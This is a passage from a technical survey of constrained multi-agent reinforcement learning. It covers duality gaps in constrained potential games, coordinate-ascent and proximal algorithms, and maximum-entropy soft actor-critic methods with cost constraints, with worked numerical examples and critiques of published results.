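Alatur and colleagues used a milder example to prove that strong duality can fail in constrained Markov potential games. Two agents with a common reward each choose option 1 or option 2. The reward is 3 if both choose option 1, 4 if both choose option 2, and 2 if they differ. Only choosing option 2 together incurs a cost, which is 1, and the budget is again 0.5. The best reward within the budget is about 3.09, while the dual value is 3.5. At the optimal dual multiplier, λ = 1, the Lagrangian is maximised both when the agents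 always choose option 1, which stays within the budget and gives a reward of 3, and when they always choose option 2, which exceeds the budget.

Closing the gap would not be enough either. Alatur and colleagues changed the example so that agents earn 3 when they differ. This closes the gap, since both values become 3.5, but at λ = 1 the penalty exactly cancels the extra reward, so every joint policy is a maximiser. Some of these policies exceed the budget, and others stay within it but are not equilibria. For example, if both agents choose at random, they earn 3.25, and either could raise this to 3.5 by always choosing option 2, at a cost of 0.5, which the budget allows.

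The method fails here because the agents have to randomise separately, not because their interests conflict, since they all share a common reward. Some coupled constraints create no duality gap. In the corridor game with pq ≤ 0.1, the dual value is 4.2, which equals the best achievable welfare. However, B is indifferent at the corresponding multiplier of 2, so a learner could still swing between always and never entering. Alatur and colleagues also note that earlier multiplier methods performed well in experiments with cooperative teams but came without guarantees. A designer who uses one should check the constraint cost of the final joint policy rather than rely on the multiplier.

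### Sharing a coin

The last row of the table shows that a shared coin would close the gap. If both agents act only on heads, they receive an average reward of 1 at a cost of 0.5. More generally, a central controller that picks the joint action faces a single-agent problem, to which strong duality applies. The solution is a distribution over joint actions, which the agents may be unable to reproduce without a common signal.

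Agents with individual objectives must also be willing to follow the signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to one-shot games with coupled constraints, requiring only that no agent gain by disobeying in a way that keeps the constraints satisfied. It shows that such an equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium of the game without constraints.

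The corridor example shows why. Without the limit, each robot always gains by entering, so the only correlated equilibrium has both enter every time. With the limit, a mediator could send both robots in 10 per cent of the time, A alone 26.7 per cent and B alone 63.3 per cent. Whenever the mediator tells a robot to stay out, the other is inside, so entering would raise the chance of a meeting above 10 per cent. A robot could offset this by sometimes staying out when told to enter, but it would lose more entries than it gained. Each robot earns about 1.47, compared with 0.89 in the equal-reward equilibrium where they randomised independently at the same risk.

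*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) learns this kind of equilibrium using one multiplier per agent. For fixed multipliers, the agents' learned values and joint policy approach a correlated equilibrium of the game whose rewards include the constraints weighted by those multipliers. The multipliers then approach the minimisers of the agents' separate dual problems. These results hold in the limit and don't establish how long learning takes. In 2022, Chen, Ma and Zhou introduced a primal-dual algorithm for correlated equilibria of constrained Markov games. According to Feng, Dorothy and Fu's *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (2025), this algorithm returns a policy drawn uniformly from those that arose during training. If all agents use the same draw, it serves as their shared source of randomness.

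Agents can also mix policies by switching between them over time instead of choosing one at random. Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, allow individual rewards and several costs that depend on the joint action. The agents find a Nash equilibrium of a Lagrangian game, in which the costs, weighted by the current multipliers, are subtracted from the rewards. They play this equilibrium for a fixed number of steps, update the multipliers from the costs they incurred, and repeat. The solution is the whole sequence of policies. Das and colleagues prove that this sequence is a Nash equilibrium in policies that change over time, and that it meets the long-run cost limits with probability one.

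In the two-agent example, such a sequence could have both agents act in one period and neither in the next. They would earn 1 on average and stay within the budget over time, though not in every period. Because the multiplier determines when they switch, they have to keep updating it after training ends.

The method also relies on a routine that solves the penalized game for each setting of the multipliers, and the result depends on which equilibrium the routine returns. In the two-agent example, "both act" is an equilibrium at every multiplier value, and a routine that always returned it would never bring the cost down. A guarantee of feasibility has to exclude such cases by assumption. Das and colleagues do not analyze how much computation the method needs, and their numerical test uses agents with identical interests, so it doesn't show how the method performs when interests conflict.

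### A disputed condition for strong duality

Feng and colleagues try to make the shared multiplier work for potential games with individual rewards and one common cost. They give a theorem that strong duality holds under the strong Slater condition, which requires that each agent can keep the joint cost below budget whatever the others do. They propose testing this condition with a contest for each agent, in which the agent tries to minimise the cost and all the others act as a single opponent trying to maximise it. The condition holds if the equilibrium cost of every contest is below the budget.

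The "both act" example fails the test, because an opponent that always acts brings the cost to 1. But the counterexample from Alatur and colleagues passes it. Either agent can bring the cost to zero by choosing option 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The gap between 3.09 and 3.5 remains, so the theorem can't be right as stated for agents that randomise independently. (In the printed dual problem, the maximum runs over policies that already satisfy the constraint. Strong duality is then true but trivial, and the algorithm solves a different problem.)

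The error also affects the convergence result. In each round, Feng and colleagues' algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game under the current multiplier, then adjusts the multiplier. After T rounds it draws one of the resulting policies at random. Feng and colleagues claim that this policy's expected excess over the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from the equilibrium solver's error. Suppose that in the counterexample the solver always returns the equilibrium with the highest potential. Both agents then choose option 2 when the multiplier is below 1, for a cost of 1, and option 1 when it is above 1, for a cost of 0. The multiplier rises to 1 and stays close to it, so about half of the policies exceed the budget by 0.5, and the expected excess stays near 0.25 however long training lasts. The average cost of the mixture does approach 0.5, which is the guarantee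 a shared coin would give.

### Taking turns

Alatur and colleagues give up on a common price and let the agents take turns, so that each faces a single-agent problem, where strong duality holds. Their algorithm, CA-CMPG (coordinate ascent for constrained Markov potential games), starts from a joint policy that satisfies the constraints and repeats three steps:

1. Each agent computes a nearly best policy against the others' current policies, subject to all the constraints.
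2. Each agent reports how much it would gain by switching.
3. The agent with the largest gain switches. If no gain exceeds ε/2, the algorithm stops.

Each switch raises the potential by more than ε/2. With n agents, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can't rise by more than nH in total, so there are at most 2nH/ε switches. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, that is 240. If no agent can gain more than ε/2 by switching to its computed policy, and each computed policy is within ε/2 of the best response to the other agents' policies, the joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The argument works for individual rewards as long as the game has a potential.

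Finding a feasible policy to start from may be hard. It is easy with one constraint, because a central planner can minimise the joint cost with a deterministic policy, and each agent can then follow its own part. It is also easy if the agents' states evolve separately and the cost is a sum of individual terms. The solver in step 1 must never exceed a budget, even slightly, or the algorithm may get stuck at a joint policy that is neither feasible nor an equilibrium.

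The equilibrium can be poor. In the two-agent example, if neither agent acts at the start, the constraint is satisfied and neither gains by changing its policy alone, so the algorithm stops immediately with a reward of zero. If both start by acting with probability 0.1, the first to update raises its probability to 0.444, which uses up the budget. The other then can't raise its own, and they end up with a reward of 0.089, about half of what is possible.

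When the agents don't know the transition rule, the bound on the number of samples they need depends on how they can collect them. If they can query a simulator for any state and action, the bound grows as H⁸/(ε³ζ²), where ζ is the margin in the strong Slater condition. If they have to learn by acting and stay within the expected-cost budget while they learn, it grows as H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²), where c is a margin available to each agent whenever the others' policies are feasible. Doubling the episode length H would multiply the first bound by 256 and the second by 1,024. Both bounds cover a single constraint.

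Alatur and colleagues ran two simulations with known transitions. In one, two agents in a 4-by-4 grid world maximised the sum of their rewards while keeping the cost, the expected number of collisions, below 0.1. Over 20 runs, the cost rose from zero to about the limit, and the agents collided with probability 0.1. Solving the dual problem could instead return a policy under which they always collide.

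The other simulation, which had individual rewards, was a two-step version of the eight-agent congestion game that Leonardos and colleagues used. The cost was 1 if more than half of the agents chose the same action at the first step in the low-reward state, and the budget was 0.5. Over 50 runs the agents again reached an equilibrium. But the game starts in the low-reward state only half the time, so as described, the expected cost can't exceed 0.5 under any policy. If so, the constraint excluded no policies, and the simulation provides little evidence about safety among agents with conflicting interests.

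### Updating at the same time

Jordan and colleagues removed the need to take turns with an independent algorithm called iProxCMPG. It has no multiplier. Written for maximisation, the ideal update chooses the next joint policy π to maximise

Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖² / 2η

subject to

C(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖² / 2η + β ≤ d,

where πₜ is the current joint policy, η is a step size, β is a small safety buffer, and ‖π − πₜ‖ is the distance between the two policies. Both the potential and the cost are awkwardly curved functions of the policies. If η is small enough, the squared distance outweighs that curvature, so each update is a well-behaved problem with one solution. It also tightens the limit for policies far from the current one. An exact solution therefore always stays within the budget by at least β.

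The agents don't know Φ and can't see one another's policies, so they approximate this update with many small steps. At each step, every agent estimates the joint cost from its own record of the episode:

- If the cost is within the limit, up to a tolerance that shrinks over time, the agent moves its policy in the direction that raises its own reward.
- If the cost is over the limit, the agent moves its policy in the direction that lowers the joint cost.

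Either way, the step also pulls the agent's policy back towards its part of πₜ. All the agents update at once. After K small steps, they randomly choose one of the steps in the second half of the run at which the cost passed the test, and adopt the policies from that step. The analysis requires every agent to choose the same step, so the agents must share a little randomness. They also have to run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge is a form of implicit coordination.

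The convergence proof assumes that the initial joint policy is strictly within the budget, and that from any such policy, the agents can reach one that satisfies the tightened constraint by a fixed margin. The starting distribution must also cover every state that the agents' policies can visit. Under these conditions, at least one of the joint policies produced during training is an ε-Nash equilibrium, in expectation if the agents estimate gradients from samples. The theorem doesn't identify which one, or guarantee that the last policy is good.

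| Algorithm | What the agents can use | Growth of the bound | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-CMPG | Simulator for any state and action | 1/ε³ samples | × 8 |
| CA-CMPG | Safe exploration, taking turns | 1/ε⁵ samples | × 32 |
| iProxCMPG | Exact gradients | 1/ε⁴ updates | × 16 |
| iProxCMPG | Each agent's own episodes | 1/ε⁷ samples | × 128 |

These are upper bounds on what the algorithms need, and Jordan and colleagues leave open whether the bounds can be improved. Their exponent is 7, compared with the 5 known for independent learning without constraints, so constraints multiply the bound by 1/ε².

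Both simulations of iProxCMPG give the agents individual rewards and one common cost. The first has two, four or eight factories, each choosing between clean production, with a profit of 2, and dirty production, with a profit of 4. If any factory chooses dirty production, the next state is polluted, and every factory pays a tax of 4 in that state. The constraint is a minimum level of output. Clean production means low output, so each factory that chooses it adds 1 to the common cost, and the expected total may not exceed 12. In the second simulation, small electricity producers decide how many units to sell to a grid. Every unit adds 1 to the common cost, and the limit is 16. The agents settled near an equilibrium in both games and met the limits approximately, or on average. The published plots show only iProxCMPG, so it is unclear from them whether a plain shared multiplier would have done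 as well in such simple games.

More fundamentally, the algorithm's switching rule works only if all the agents have identical cost functions, as Jordan and colleagues assume, because the agents must agree on whether the constraint holds. If the costs are the same but the thresholds differ, the agents can adopt the strictest threshold, provided they can tell each other what it is.

### Opposed players and additive costs

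A multiplier can work for two agents when the game has the right structure. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies a zero-sum game in which each player controls only its own state. The players are coupled by a reward that depends on what both do and by a single limit on the sum of their costs.

The players' costs add up, so the constraint is linear in their visit frequencies. For a fixed opponent, the reward is also linear in a player's own frequencies. With one player minimising the reward and the other maximising it, minimax theorems then guarantee a saddle point. A common reward of 2pq is also linear in p and in q separately, but it isn't jointly concave, so when two agents both maximise it, an additive cost would not remove the duality gap. For agents that maximise a total, *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement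 Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) recovers strong duality by making the reward additive too.

In the zero-sum game, the players don't know how their states evolve. They keep a set of transition rules consistent with the data so far, choose frequencies that are optimistic within that set, and raise the multiplier when they exceed the budget. After T episodes, both the regret and the total violation are at most of order

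(|X| + |Y|) L √(T (|A| + |B|)),

where |X| and |Y| count the players' states, |A| and |B| their actions, and L is the length of an episode. Regret here compares the players' choices with an equilibrium computed in hindsight. Because both bounds grow with √T, the bounds on the averages per episode shrink towards zero.

The result assumes that some joint policy satisfies the budget with slack. It also assumes that the players see the whole reward and cost functions after each episode, which is more information than independent learners get. The rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs must come from a fixed distribution. If the constraints could also change arbitrarily, no algorithm could keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than T. The violation measure adds up the differences between cost and budget across episodes and only then sets a negative total to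 zero, so low-cost episodes can cancel out unsafe ones.

### Costs that differ between agents

Individual costs are easiest to handle when no agent can affect another's. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Potential Games with Private Uncoupled Constraints* (2024) gives a decentralised method for that case and leaves coupled constraints to later work.

In principle, CA-CMPG can also handle costs that other agents can raise, such as robot B's battery cost, because every agent has to respect every constraint. But the agents have to take turns and know one another's constraints, and the sample bounds hold for only one cost.

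The same approach works in games that only nearly have a potential. In *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, Das and Eksin (2024) have each agent compute its best response with a single-agent solver for constrained problems. They show that an approximate constrained Nash policy exists whenever some stationary policy is feasible. As in the games that Guo and colleagues studied, α limits the accuracy. When an agent gains g by switching policies, the potential rises by at least g − α, so only gains larger than α are sure to raise the potential and bring the process closer to an end. The agents also need an upper bound on α in advance. Das and colleagues' later method does not need a potential, but its policies never stop changing.

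Learning with multipliers is harder when each agent is responsible only for its own constraint than when all agents share the same constraints. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) proves that equilibria exist in a class of games with individual constraints, but its learning methods cover only potential games with shared constraints and assume noiseless gradients.

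The charger example illustrates a problem that an independent algorithm would have to overcome. Suppose both robots used the switching rule of iProxCMPG, each with its own cost. B, whose cost is above budget, would change its policy to lower it, without success, while A, whose cost is within budget, would go on learning to park in front of the charger.

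## Maximum-entropy policies under safety constraints

A multiplier determines what reward an agent maximises, but the agent still needs an algorithm to maximise it. A popular choice is soft actor-critic, which gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus helps in several ways, but it conflicts with safety because an agent that acts randomly will sometimes pick an unsafe action.

### Entropy and the soft objective

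The entropy of a policy in state s measures how random its choice is:

H(π(· | s)) = − Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

where log is the natural logarithm. With two actions, entropy is 0.69 if the agent picks each half the time, 0.33 if it picks one of them nine times out of ten, and 0 if it always picks the same one. The soft, or maximum-entropy, objective adds this to the reward at every step:

E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)))]

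The temperature α weights entropy against reward, so the scale of the rewards matters. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the ordinary optimal policy, but Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that a maximum-entropy learner needs a new temperature to compensate.

The Bellman equation changes in one place, because the value of the next state now includes its entropy bonus:

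Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)]

To find the best policy in one state, suppose the agent moves a little probability from action b to action a. The soft value changes in proportion to

[Q(a) − α log π(a)] − [Q(b) − α log π(b)].

At the optimum no such move can help, so Q(a) − α log π(a) must be the same number for every action. That number is V, and solving for π gives

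π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α), with V(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α).

Better actions are exponentially more likely, and no action has probability zero.

Garrido-Merchán works through a state with three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the soft value is 1.680 and the agent picks the best action only 50.6 per cent of the time. At 0.1, the soft value is 1.0007 and the agent picks the best action 99.3 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 during training therefore reduces the reported value by 0.68, although the agent's average reward rises from 0.66 to almost 1.

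### Soft actor-critic

With a finite table of states and actions, one can alternate between computing the soft Q-function and replacing the policy with its exponential. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that this converges to the optimal soft policy. Soft actor-critic approximates the two steps with neural networks and a replay buffer:

1. **Critics.** Two networks learn Q separately, and each moves towards r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)], where a′ is a fresh action from the current policy. The target uses the smaller of the two estimates, taken from slowly updated copies of the networks.
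2. **Actor.** The policy changes so as to lower the average of α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a), again with the smaller Q. This brings it closer to the exponential form.
3. **Temperature.** The designer sets a minimum average entropy H̄. The temperature rises when the policy's entropy is below H̄ and falls when it is above.

The two critics reduce overestimation. An actor is trained to favor actions with high estimated values, so it tends to favor those that a critic overestimates. Two critics seldom overestimate the same action, so taking the smaller estimate removes much of the error. Haarnoja and colleagues found that training with a single critic worked even for controlling a humanoid robot with 21 controls, but that training with two was significantly faster. *SACn* (2025) still describes twin critics and slow copies as standard parts of the algorithm.

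The temperature rule is an instance of the multiplier method in which the entropy floor is the constraint and α is its multiplier. Because the floor applies to entropy averaged over states, the agent can act almost deterministically where one action is clearly best and randomly where several are about equally good.

### Adding a cost

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a second multiplier to soft actor-critic. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues describe it as having two adaptive weights, one for entropy and one for safety. They warn that it finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) used the same combination on a physical robot, updating the safety critic and its multiplier after each soft actor-critic update.

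Adding an entropy term fixes one weakness of the multiplier method. At the correct multiplier of 0.15, nothing made the delivery vehicle from the first section take the fast route on the ideal one trip in four. With an entropy temperature of 1, its probability of taking the fast route falls smoothly as the multiplier rises, reaching one quarter at about 0.177.

### A soft critic for each agent

When agents have individual objectives, each needs its own copy of everything: two soft critics Qᵢ, a temperature αᵢ, a cost critic Gᵢ and a multiplier λᵢ. In centralised training the critics may see the state and all the actions:

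```
repeat
    act with the current policies; store s, all actions, rewards and costs, and s′
    draw a batch; draw the next joint action a′ from the current policies at s′
    for every agent i
        move both Qᵢ towards   rᵢ + γ [min Qᵢ(s′, a′) − αᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ′ | s′)]
        move Gᵢ towards        cᵢ + γ Gᵢ(s′, a′)
        draw a joint action a from the current policies at s
        change πᵢ to lower     αᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) − min Qᵢ(s, a) + λᵢ Gᵢ(s, a)
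        αᵢ ← max(0, αᵢ + η (H̄ᵢ − entropy of πᵢ))
        λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Ĉᵢ − dᵢ))
```

The estimate Ĉᵢ has to describe the current policies, so it should come from recent episodes and not from the whole buffer. When a constraint is shared, all agents use the same cost critic and multiplier.

Cooperative algorithms usually have one joint critic instead. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give all agents a common reward and maximise

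E[Σₜ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α Σᵢ H(πᵢ(· | sₜ)))].

Here every agent also earns a bonus for the randomness of the others. This makes no difference in a game with a single state, because an agent can't change the others' entropy. With several states, an agent can change it by steering the team towards states where its teammates have many good actions. If α is 0.5 and a teammate has two equally good actions in one state but only one in another, the first state's value is 0.35 higher under the joint objective. If each agent counted only its own entropy, it would ignore this difference, so even agents with a team reward would have slightly different objectives. Summing the entropies gives them all the same objective.

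### Quantal response equilibrium

Suppose the other agents' policies are fixed, and leave the costs aside for now. Agent i then faces a single-agent problem, and its best soft policy is

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)/αᵢ),

where Q̄ᵢ averages Qᵢ over the others' actions. If this holds for all agents at once, none of them can raise its own soft objective, and the joint policy is a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 to model people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. The exponential version is the "logit" case. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states the general definition, in which each agent's response must vary continuously with the values of its actions, favour better actions and give every action a positive probability.

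Adding a cost multiplier λᵢ subtracts λᵢ times the average of Gᵢ from Q̄ᵢ in the exponent. A quantal response equilibrium of this penalised game may violate the constraints unless the multipliers are right.

The merging example from the second section shows how the result differs from a Nash equilibrium. Pushing ahead always earns a driver 1 more than yielding, so at the only Nash equilibrium both drivers push ahead and each earns 1.

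| Temperature | Chance that a driver pushes | Average reward to each | Gain from always pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.54 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 0.00005 |

The drivers do better at a high temperature because each gains when the other randomly yields. In general, an agent at a quantal response equilibrium could gain at most αᵢ log |Aᵢ| / (1 − γ) in ordinary return by switching policies, because that is the largest entropy bonus it could lose. This bound can be loose; for example, it is 6.9 with two actions, γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 0.1.

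Agents with opposed objectives also have quantal response equilibria. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the equilibrium equations for two-player zero-sum games and uses them to infer the rewards from how often the players choose each action. Garrido-Merchán follows the equilibrium of a small zero-sum game as the temperature falls. The two players choose their first actions with probabilities 0.489 and 0.391 at a temperature of 1, 0.418 and 0.387 at 0.2, and 0.401 and 0.399 at 0.01. At the Nash equilibrium, both probabilities are 0.4.

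*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to simulated traffic, giving each car its own reward and soft critic. It claims that as the temperature falls, each agent's policy becomes uniform over its best actions. Garrido-Merchán's game is a counterexample, since both actions are equally good at its Nash equilibrium but the players choose them 40 and 60 per cent of the time.

Pham and colleagues also define the equilibrium with ordinary Q-values, while their algorithm learns soft ones. The two are equal in a one-shot game but not over several steps. Suppose one action leads to a state with a single option worth 1, and another leads to a state with two options worth 1 each. Without discounting, the ordinary values of the two actions are equal, so an agent using them would choose each action half the time. The soft value of the second action is higher by α log 2, so an agent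 using soft values would choose it two-thirds of the time at any positive temperature.

### Reasons for the bonus

The usual argument for maximizing entropy is that it improves exploration. In single-agent tests, Haarnoja and colleagues found that soft actor-critic learned difficult tasks faster than competing algorithms. But random actions don't necessarily take an agent anywhere new. A robot that steps left or right at random is typically only about ten steps from its starting point after 100 steps. Yang and colleagues make the same point about continuous control and add a separate reward for moving to distant states. The multi-agent evidence for the exploration argument is mixed. In rover experiments by Aydeniz and colleagues, agents given a bonus for random actions did worse than agents given no bonus when the cost limit was tight.

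A better-supported argument is that entropy stops agents from committing too early. Liu, Zhong and colleagues ran tests on a game in which two agents with a common reward earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and 20 if both choose C. All three outcomes are Nash equilibria. When the agents began by choosing A 60 per cent of the time, MAPPO settled on A, while HASAC, their soft actor-critic, reached C.

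Agents can also get stuck in a bad equilibrium under constraints. In the two-agent example from the previous section, "both act" remained an equilibrium however large the penalty weight on the cost became, because neither agent could lower the cost alone. With entropy regularization, each agent sometimes stays out at random, which gives the other a reason to stay out too. At a temperature of 0.5, the equilibrium near "both act" disappears once the penalty weight exceeds about 8.5, but at 0.1 the weight would have to exceed about 18 million. A temperature low enough to make these random choices rare may therefore be too low to move the agents out of the equilibrium.

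Entropy also smooths each agent's response to the others. In matching pennies without entropy, a player who wants to match should always play heads if the opponent plays heads 51 per cent of the time, and always play tails if the opponent plays heads 49 per cent of the time. With entropy at a temperature of 1, the player's probability of heads only moves from 51 to 49 per cent. This smoothness makes convergence easier to prove, though further assumptions are usually necessary. For instance, *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) leaves open how its algorithm behaves in games that are not strongly monotone.

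For agents with individual rewards, the clearest measured benefit is realism. Pham and colleagues compared EvoQRE with CCE-MASAC, which assumes perfectly rational drivers, on recorded traffic. EvoQRE predicted human driving better, with an average error of 2.83 bits per action against 3.44 for CCE-MASAC, and its collision rate was almost the same, at 1.2 per cent against 1.1. Giving cars different temperatures also raised a score for social realism from 0.847 to 0.863. The prediction error and the realism score measure how well the cars imitate people rather than how safely they drive.

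### How often the unsafe action comes up

Suppose that in some state the safe action is worth 1 more than the unsafe one, after any penalty for cost. An agent with temperature α picks the unsafe action with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/α)). If ten agents face this choice at each of 1,000 steps, they make 10,000 choices:

| Temperature | Unsafe, per choice | Expected unsafe acts | Chance of at least one |
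|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 1,192 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.07 | 0.00006% | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The reassuring result of the last step depends on an accurate critic. If the critics underestimate the difference in value between the safe and unsafe actions as 0.5, agents with a temperature of 0.1 will choose the unsafe action 0.67 per cent of the time. With nine equally bad actions instead of one, the risk per choice is about nine times as high.

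Pham and colleagues measured something similar in traffic. They varied the temperature and counted the scenarios in which two cars came within three seconds of a collision:

| Temperature | Scenarios with a near-collision | Error in predicting human driving (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.2% | 2.96 |
| 0.2 | 21.6% | 2.85 |
| 0.1 | 14.7% | 2.81 |
| 0.067 | 8.1% | 2.88 |

The most human-like setting was not the safest. This suited Pham and colleagues, who wanted a simulator that could produce dangerous situations on demand, but a designer of real cars would want the temperature in the bottom row or an even lower one.

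### Keeping randomness away from danger

The simplest remedy is to train with an entropy bonus and remove the policy's randomness afterwards. Haarnoja and colleagues did this when they evaluated soft actor-critic, using the mean of the policy's distribution instead of sampling from it. This does not make training safer, and it can violate a constraint that the random policy satisfied. For example, if the delivery vehicle's budget were 30, it should take the fast route on three trips in four. Always choosing the most likely action would then mean always taking the fast route, which would incur a cost of 40.

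With several agents, removing the randomness can also destroy the equilibrium. In Garrido-Merchán's zero-sum game at a temperature of 1, both players slightly favour their second action. If both always play it, one loses 1 per round and could win 1 by changing its action. Lowering the temperature gradually while the agents continue to learn gives them a chance to adjust.

A cost critic offers protection during training as well. Suppose the unsafe action earns 1 more reward than the safe one and incurs a cost of 1. To hold its probability at p, the multiplier must be

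λ = 1 + α log((1 − p)/p).

At a temperature of 0.1, the multiplier must be 1.46 to limit unsafe acts to one in a hundred and 2.38 to limit them to one in a million. At a temperature of 0.5, it must be 3.30 and 7.91, respectively. No finite multiplier reduces the probability of an unsafe act to zero, so a maximum-entropy agent can't meet a budget of zero in a state where an unsafe action is available.

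Automatic temperature tuning can make this worse. Suppose an agent has a single state, these two actions, a budget of 0.05 and an entropy floor of 0.3. The budget allows at most 5 per cent unsafe actions, but an entropy of 0.3 requires a probability of at least 8.9 per cent on the less likely action. No policy satisfies both, so the multiplier and the temperature drive each other up without limit. A designer should check that some policy can meet both the floor and the budget, or drop the floor late in training.

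Only an action filter can remove the unsafe action altogether, by setting its probability to zero and letting the agent randomise among the rest. The agents then play a quantal response equilibrium of a smaller game, provided the filter's list of safe actions doesn't depend on what the other agents are doing at that moment. As with the safety layers described earlier, somebody has to know in advance which actions are unsafe.

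Yang and colleagues obtain that knowledge by training a "guide" policy in a laboratory or simulator, where accidents are acceptable. The guide learns to explore within the cost limit without knowing the eventual task. It then collects the first data on the real task, while a second policy learns to imitate the guide until it is safe enough to act alone. They prove that a policy that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in use if the two settings have the same actions and equivalent costs, and the real cost limit is no stricter. The method is for one agent. With several agents, the costs would match only if the other agents behaved the same way in both settings.

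### WCMASAC

Worst-case multi-agent soft actor-critic (WCMASAC) is the most direct attempt to combine entropy maximization, multiple agents and a stricter kind of safety. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Safety Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), all agents share one reward, but each agent i has its own costs Cᵢⱼ and budgets dᵢⱼ, and the costs may depend on every agent's actions. The constraint limits tail risk, measured over the worst fraction ω of cases.

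The cost critic predicts a set of quantiles of future cost, because estimating a tail requires the distribution and not just its mean. Suppose it predicts ten equally likely costs for some joint action: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12. The mean is 2.5, but with ω = 0.2 the tail estimate is the average of the worst two, which is 9. Training moves the predicted distribution towards the immediate cost plus the discounted distribution at the next step.

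**The equilibrium formula.** With temperature β and multipliers μᵢⱼ, agent i's equilibrium policy is

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ exp{ (1/β) [ E Q(s, a) − Σⱼ (μᵢⱼ/ω) E φ̂(Cᵢⱼ) ] },

where the averages run over the other agents' actions. The function φ̂ equals the cost if it falls in the worst fraction ω and zero otherwise, so dividing its average by ω gives the tail average. This is the usual exponential policy with a penalty for tail risk.

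Suppose a risky action is worth 1 more than a safe one but has a 5 per cent chance of incurring a cost of 10. Its mean cost is 0.5, and its average cost in the worst tenth of cases is 5. With a multiplier of 0.4 and a temperature of 0.5, an agent penalised for the mean cost would choose the risky action 83 per cent of the time, while one penalised for the worst-tenth average would choose it 12 per cent of the time. The probability is not zero because the formula gives every action some weight.

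The agents improve their policies one at a time, each taking into account the new policies of agents that have already updated and the old policies of the rest. A decomposition result for team rewards guarantees that the successive gains add up to the team's total gain, so no agent's improvement undoes another's.

The costs also need a decomposition. Liu, Yuan and colleagues assume that the joint action with the highest tail risk consists of each agent's individually riskiest action. From this they conclude that the quantiles of the joint cost are weighted sums of the individual agents' quantiles. They consider this a good fit for most cooperative tasks.

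Simple collisions don't satisfy the assumption, because when two robots meet in an aisle and crash only if both choose the same lane, neither lane is risky in itself. The assumption also doesn't imply that the cost is a sum of individual terms. In the corridor from the third section, entering is the riskier action for both robots, as the assumption requires, and the cost is 1 only if both enter. If the cost were such a sum, the costs of "both enter" and "neither enters" would add up to the same total as the costs of the two cases in which one robot enters alone. Here the first total is 1 and the second is 0.

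When the total cost is the sum of the agents' costs, adding up quantiles is conservative because it assumes that the agents' worst cases always coincide. For example, if two agents each independently incur a cost of 10 with probability 0.1, each has a tail average of 10 over its worst tenth of cases. These tail averages sum to 20, but the tail average of the combined cost is 11.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues state that each round of updates satisfies the constraints and never lowers the soft Q-function. That can't hold from every starting point, because agents that begin with a high-return but unsafe policy may have to accept a lower return to become safe. They also state that the policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium within the constraints. In the abstract on the conference website, they instead claim convergence to a generalised Nash equilibrium, which differs from a quantal response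 equilibrium at any positive temperature.

The tests used six Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which two to six agents control the joints of one simulated robot. The robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit.

| Compared with | WCMASAC's reward | WCMASAC's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | higher in all six tasks | lower in all six |
| MAPPO with multipliers | higher in all six | lower in two, slightly higher in three |
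| HASAC, without constraints | lower | far lower |
| HASAC with an expected-cost limit | not singled out | lower in four |

WCMASAC stayed within its cost limits in every task, whereas MACPO exceeded them in five and MAPPO with multipliers occasionally exceeded them in three. Lowering ω from 0.99 to 0.5 and then to 0.01 made the agents more cautious, which reduced both reward and cost.

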